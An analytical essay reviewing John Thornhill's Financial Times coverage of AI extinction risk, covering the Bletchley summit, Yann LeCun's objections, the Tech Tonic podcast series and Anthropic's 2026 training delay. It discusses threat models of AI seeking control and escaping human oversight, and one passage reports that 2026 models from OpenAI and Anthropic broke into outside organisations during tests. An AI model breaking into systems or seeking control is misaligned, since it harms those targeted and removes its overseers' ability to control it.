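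Lazar, Howard and Narayanan made the ethics camp's best case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on 30 May 2023 in answer to the extinction statement. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that most of the signatories seemed to think runaway AI still needed an unpredictable scientific advance. People can already reduce existing harms. They added that a malicious or careless person could use AI to do similar damage long before an AI went rogue by itself, and asked why anyone should trust us to handle future risks if we wouldn't do the hard work on present ones. This is persuasive as long as the advance is far off. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, Lazar and colleagues wrote, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.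 Yudkowsky had already called for such a shutdown.

### What if the long term is short?

Thornhill sorted risks by when they would arrive, favouring enforcement for the immediate ones and debate for the rest. But a later danger may still need work sooner if the remedy takes long enough to prepare. According to his own source, AGI was conceivable by 2030, so the "longer-term" problem was perhaps seven years away, and an international agency could easily take that long to negotiate. Hogarth thought governments had only until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the most advanced chips.

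The ethics camp could fairly answer that such forecasts have a poor record. In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultra-intelligent machine within the twentieth century. But his mistake wasn't much of a reason to relax in 2023, when machines were passing professional exams. The uncertainty about dates also means that AGI could come earlier than expected as well as later.

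Hogarth's approach was better because it sorted AI systems by how much damage they could do, so nobody had to agree on when AGI would arrive. He would have regulated narrow AI products like new medicines, which need clinical trials before sale, and attempts at AGI like experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which are subject to strict controls and occasional moratoria. Regulators would still have to decide which projects count as attempts at AGI, and a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 could plausibly belong in either group.

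### Private companies and the race in 2026

Thornhill's claim that private companies alone won't safeguard society has held up well, although the companies have done more than he might have expected. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment. OpenAI wants to pace development too, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to make such sacrifices. But Anthropic chose the length of its own delay, and six weeks is short compared with the thirty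 years that Yudkowsky thought safety might need. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. A company that stopped for much longer could lose its place to a less careful rival. Amodei is now asking for legislation, including outside audits and a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, the process Good described.

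## How did he cover Hinton's warning and the extinction statement?

Thornhill does not seem to have written an FT column about Hinton's departure from Google or about the extinction statement. We can't infer his view of either from this, since a weekly columnist has many other subjects. In August 2023, for instance, he wrote "The sceptical case on generative AI". One of its points, according to Pathway (2023), a French start-up he used as an example, was that investors were betting on companies that could use the technology to solve real-world problems. He returned to the larger danger in November, with a column about the British government's AI safety summit and a podcast series that included both supporters and critics of the spring's warnings.

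### The Bletchley summit

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had broken codes during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU promising to work together on the risks of advanced AI. In his Financial Times column that week, Thornhill called the declaration "worthy but toothless". He thought an executive order President Biden had signed two days before the summit would prove "far more consequential".

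Biden's order assigned work to more than 25 government agencies and, in Thornhill's account, dealt with current harms such as discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy and security. Thornhill had wanted something close to this in April, when he asked every regulator to work out how AI might affect its own field. He quoted Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who found the order imperfect but much nearer to "real policy".

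"Toothless" was a fair description. The AI companies agreed at the summit to give governments early access to their models, but MoneyWeek's *The jury's out on the AI summit at Bletchley Park* described the promise as light on detail and strikingly similar to one announced in June. But Thornhill overstated the contrast with Biden's order. According to MoneyWeek, the order also imposed testing and reporting requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, and required any company whose model could threaten national security to share how it was keeping the model safe. Those rules concern future catastrophes at least as much as present harms.

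His prediction about the order now looks doubtful. Thornhill warned that the administration would struggle to turn the order into legislation because Washington was so divided, and that proved to be its weak point when Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Rishi Sunak made permanent at the time of the summit, outlasted the order.

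Thornhill thought the summit had "certainly succeeded" in its main goal of starting a global conversation about the most advanced models. A few years earlier, he wrote, no politician had talked much about AI, and now it was hard to get them to stop. American and Chinese officials had also shared a stage. He didn't say in the column how likely he thought the extreme risks under discussion were.

He was more interested in who was building the technology. Google, Meta and Microsoft had combined revenues of almost $600bn in 2022 and a market value of $5tn, more than double that of the 100 largest companies listed in Britain. He wrote that, for the moment, such companies faced few constraints on how they developed AI except their own codes of ethics. He thought the biggest question the summit had left unanswered was whether profit-seeking companies were the best organisations to pursue AGI, and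 he wanted the next summit to start there. He again mentioned the proposal for an international agency like Cern, but this time he attributed it to "some experts" and did not repeat that it was a smart idea.

To support the question, Thornhill quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had told the BBC that AI was too important for Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things, and that developers should look to the scientific method. As Thornhill said, this is striking from the head of a leading lab. But Hassabis was objecting to a way of working, not to private ownership, and companies and government laboratories can both be methodical or careless. To support his question, Thornhill needed a different argument, about what a company does when being careful would mean losing the lead.

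### The doomers and Yann LeCun

On 14 November, Thornhill and his colleague Madhumita Murgia began the Financial Times' *Superintelligent AI* (2023), a five-part series of the Tech Tonic podcast. In the first episode, "The Doomers", they asked how close anyone was to building human-level AI and whether superintelligence posed an existential risk. These questions are poor evidence of Thornhill's own views because he and Murgia presented them together.

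They interviewed Bengio, who was worried, LeCun, who wasn't, and Yudkowsky, who the Financial Times said had been sounding the alarm for more than two decades. In April Thornhill had described Yudkowsky's language as hyperventilating and left out Yudkowsky's reasons, so including him in the opening episode was an improvement.

LeCun set out his side at length in an interview for the series, which the Financial Times published in October. He agreed with the doomers that machines would one day be more intelligent than people in most domains. He had no doubt about this and looked forward to it, because he thought such machines would help to cure diseases and combat climate change. He disagreed with Bengio and Yudkowsky about how soon this would happen and whether people would stay in control. He called the idea that AI might kill humanity, by design or by default, "preposterous".

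LeCun's best-known argument was that "intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate". People had learnt from the Terminator films to expect clever machines to take over, he said, but if the cleverest humans wanted to dominate, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. Einstein is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence always brings ambition, but Hinton's fear didn't depend on that claim. Hinton expected a machine to seek control because control is useful for almost any goal, just as someone with no interest in money still needs some to build a house. To answer him, LeCun had to show that machines wouldn't reason like this, or that we could train them not to, and the Einstein example doesn't show either.

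LeCun also thought the whole debate was "very premature" because nobody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, which no self-driving car could do. In his view, existing models did not understand how the world works and could not plan or really reason, and several "conceptual breakthroughs" were still missing. The unnamed founder in Thornhill's April column also thought a few breakthroughs were missing, yet considered AGI by 2030 conceivable. They disagreed about how long a breakthrough takes, and neither had much evidence.

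The part about planning and reasoning is out of date. Models now write most of the software at the big AI firms, and they can plan and reason well enough for much skilled work. LeCun had a stronger case about how much practice machines need, but slow learning gives less protection than he suggested. Even if one copy of a model needs ten thousand hours to learn something, every other copy can have the result immediately. This was one of the facts that had changed Hinton's mind.

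LeCun later restated the point more narrowly. TechSpot reports that he called the threat to humanity "complete B.S." and said that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, would never lead to AGI, because a system can manipulate language without being smart. If he is right, the dangerous machine will have some other design. But he also expects somebody to build machines cleverer than us eventually, so his argument implies only that the danger will come later.

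LeCun said that developers could encode "moral character" into AI systems, in the way that people enact laws to govern behaviour. "They will be under our control," he said of future intelligent machines. It is hard to see how he could know this. If nobody yet has a design for a machine as capable as a cat, nobody can be sure that a machine cleverer than a person will do as it is told. That ignorance is a reason to doubt his confidence as well as the doomers'. The comparison with law isn't reassuring either, since people break laws all the time and we rely on being able to catch them. In 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. The models were far from taking over the world, but they weren't doing what people wanted.

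LeCun compared regulating advanced AI in 2023 to regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. The United States passed its first civil aviation law in 1926, introducing pilot licences and aircraft safety certificates. When jet airliners arrived a generation later, the government already had inspectors and rules it could adapt. Early regulation can be bad, and rules written for propeller planes may suit jets poorly, but the history of flying doesn't show that governments should wait to regulate.

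His better argument was that some of the leading companies believed only they could be trusted to develop AI safely and wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that suited them and kept competitors out. He preferred open models, which anyone can use and build on, and pointed out that the internet had flourished as an open, decentralised platform. He could be right about this even if existential risk is real. A licence that costs $50 million to obtain would be a minor expense for Google but would put most start-ups out of business. Anyone who wants powerful auditors, as Thornhill did, has to explain how to stop the largest companies from setting the auditors' rules.

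LeCun also had an interest, as chief AI scientist of Meta, which was promoting its more accessible LLaMA models against the closed ones of OpenAI and Google. The FT reported the critics' reply that open models could help bad actors with disinformation, cyber warfare and bioterrorism. The internet is a weak precedent for open models, because a government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's computers, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

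LeCun's arguments don't show that the signatories of the extinction statement were wrong to want research and precautions. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) presented his remarks alongside the statement, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed. They expected to build AGI much sooner than LeCun did, so they had more reason to worry about controlling it.

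### If it might kill us, why build it?

Murgia and Thornhill put this question in "The Utopians", the second episode of *Superintelligent AI*. It is an obvious question about the extinction statement, because several signatories were building the technology they warned about. The guests were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the statement; LeCun again; and Emily Bender, the linguist who had joined Gebru in replying to the pause letter.

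Anthropic's usual answer is that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so it is better to have careful developers among the leaders. This argument is respectable if the careful company changes the outcome, for instance by finding safety methods that its rivals adopt. But it is also what Hinton called "the normal excuse", and every lab can use it. If three companies each join the race because the other two are careless, the result is three competitors and a faster race. The test is whether a company gives up anything when safety and commercial advantage conflict, and in 2023 there was little evidence either way.

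Hendrycks's position was easier to defend because he ran a non-profit and could warn about the race without having to justify taking part in it.

The two sceptics, LeCun and Bender, disagreed with each other as well as with Clark and Hendrycks. LeCun expected machines cleverer than people, which Bender thought imaginary. He wanted governments to leave research alone, while she wanted them to impose disclosure rules on companies, presumably including Meta. Bender was further from LeCun on regulation than Hendrycks was.

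The episode's further reading included an FT account of the weekend in November 2023 after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The board controlled the company on behalf of a non-profit and was supposed to put the non-profit's mission ahead of investors' returns. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, its reversal weakened the case for relying on a company's own board to restrain it.

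### The Extropians

In the fourth episode, Murgia and Thornhill looked at the ideas behind the pursuit of human-level AI, particularly those of the Extropians, a group of futurists from the early 1990s. The Extropians hoped technology would free people from their natural limits, including ageing and death, and they discussed how on a mailing list. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, explained some of their ideas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote to the list in the 1990s, so it influenced people who now warn about superintelligence as well as people who want to build it.

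The episode's two critics, Gebru and Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, both worried about the Extropians' continuing influence, according to the Financial Times. Their reasons almost certainly differed, since Leahy has warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, while Gebru dismissed such talk as fantasy.

Where an idea came from has no bearing on whether it is true. Machines could escape human control even if the first people to worry about it also wanted their heads frozen after death. The history matters more for judging the builders' motives. A project with a 90 per cent chance of curing ageing and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone might be acceptable to someone who regards death as the great enemy and sees no other way to beat it, but not to most parents of small children. If people with unusual hopes are taking the gamble for everybody,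 Thornhill's objection to Russell's book, that somebody has to decide whose preferences count, applies again.

### Has his view moved since?

Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, discussed AGI mainly in terms of share prices. He argued that the AI boom was probably both a useful industrial bubble, which would leave new technology behind, and a harmful financial one. He asked whether OpenAI, on course to burn $8.5bn of cash that year, could be worth $500bn, and added in brackets "unless it does attain AGI". So he still treated AGI as possible, but also quoted the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who called it "a meaningless thing".

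The column does not mention catastrophe, even where one might expect it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former boss, invited Thornhill to imagine what a company would be worth if it reached AGI and then superintelligence. Schmidt's own answer was "Much larger than any other company in history". He was describing Good's intelligence explosion as an investment case, and Thornhill did not raise the question of how such a company would keep the machine docile. The column was about a stock market bubble and may have had no room for the subject.

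Thornhill reported that about a third of AI investment was going into short-lived assets such as graphics chips, which stay useful for the most advanced work for only about three years. The analysts he cited thought this might make investors more disciplined. It also matters for safety because it gives companies a strong reason not to pause, since chips that sit idle for six months lose a sixth of their useful life.

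Thornhill's wording about AGI did change. In *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age* he had called it a possibility, "however remote". In November 2023 he wrote that computers "may one day" supersede human intelligence, and the 2025 column states that AI "will one day far exceed" human cognitive abilities. But that last statement comes between two quotations from Schmidt and is probably a paraphrase of him. Even if it is Thornhill's own view, it is about what machines will be able to do, and someone as unworried as LeCun could agree with it. None of this is good evidence that Thornhill became more or less afraid of extinction.

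He has continued to discuss the AI companies. In 2026 he was a guest on a Tech Tonic episode about Anthropic, whose latest model was supposedly too dangerous to release to the public. The presenter, Murad Ahmed, asked him and Cristina Criddle, an FT reporter in San Francisco, whether the company could win the race between the labs and still claim to be "the good guys of AI".
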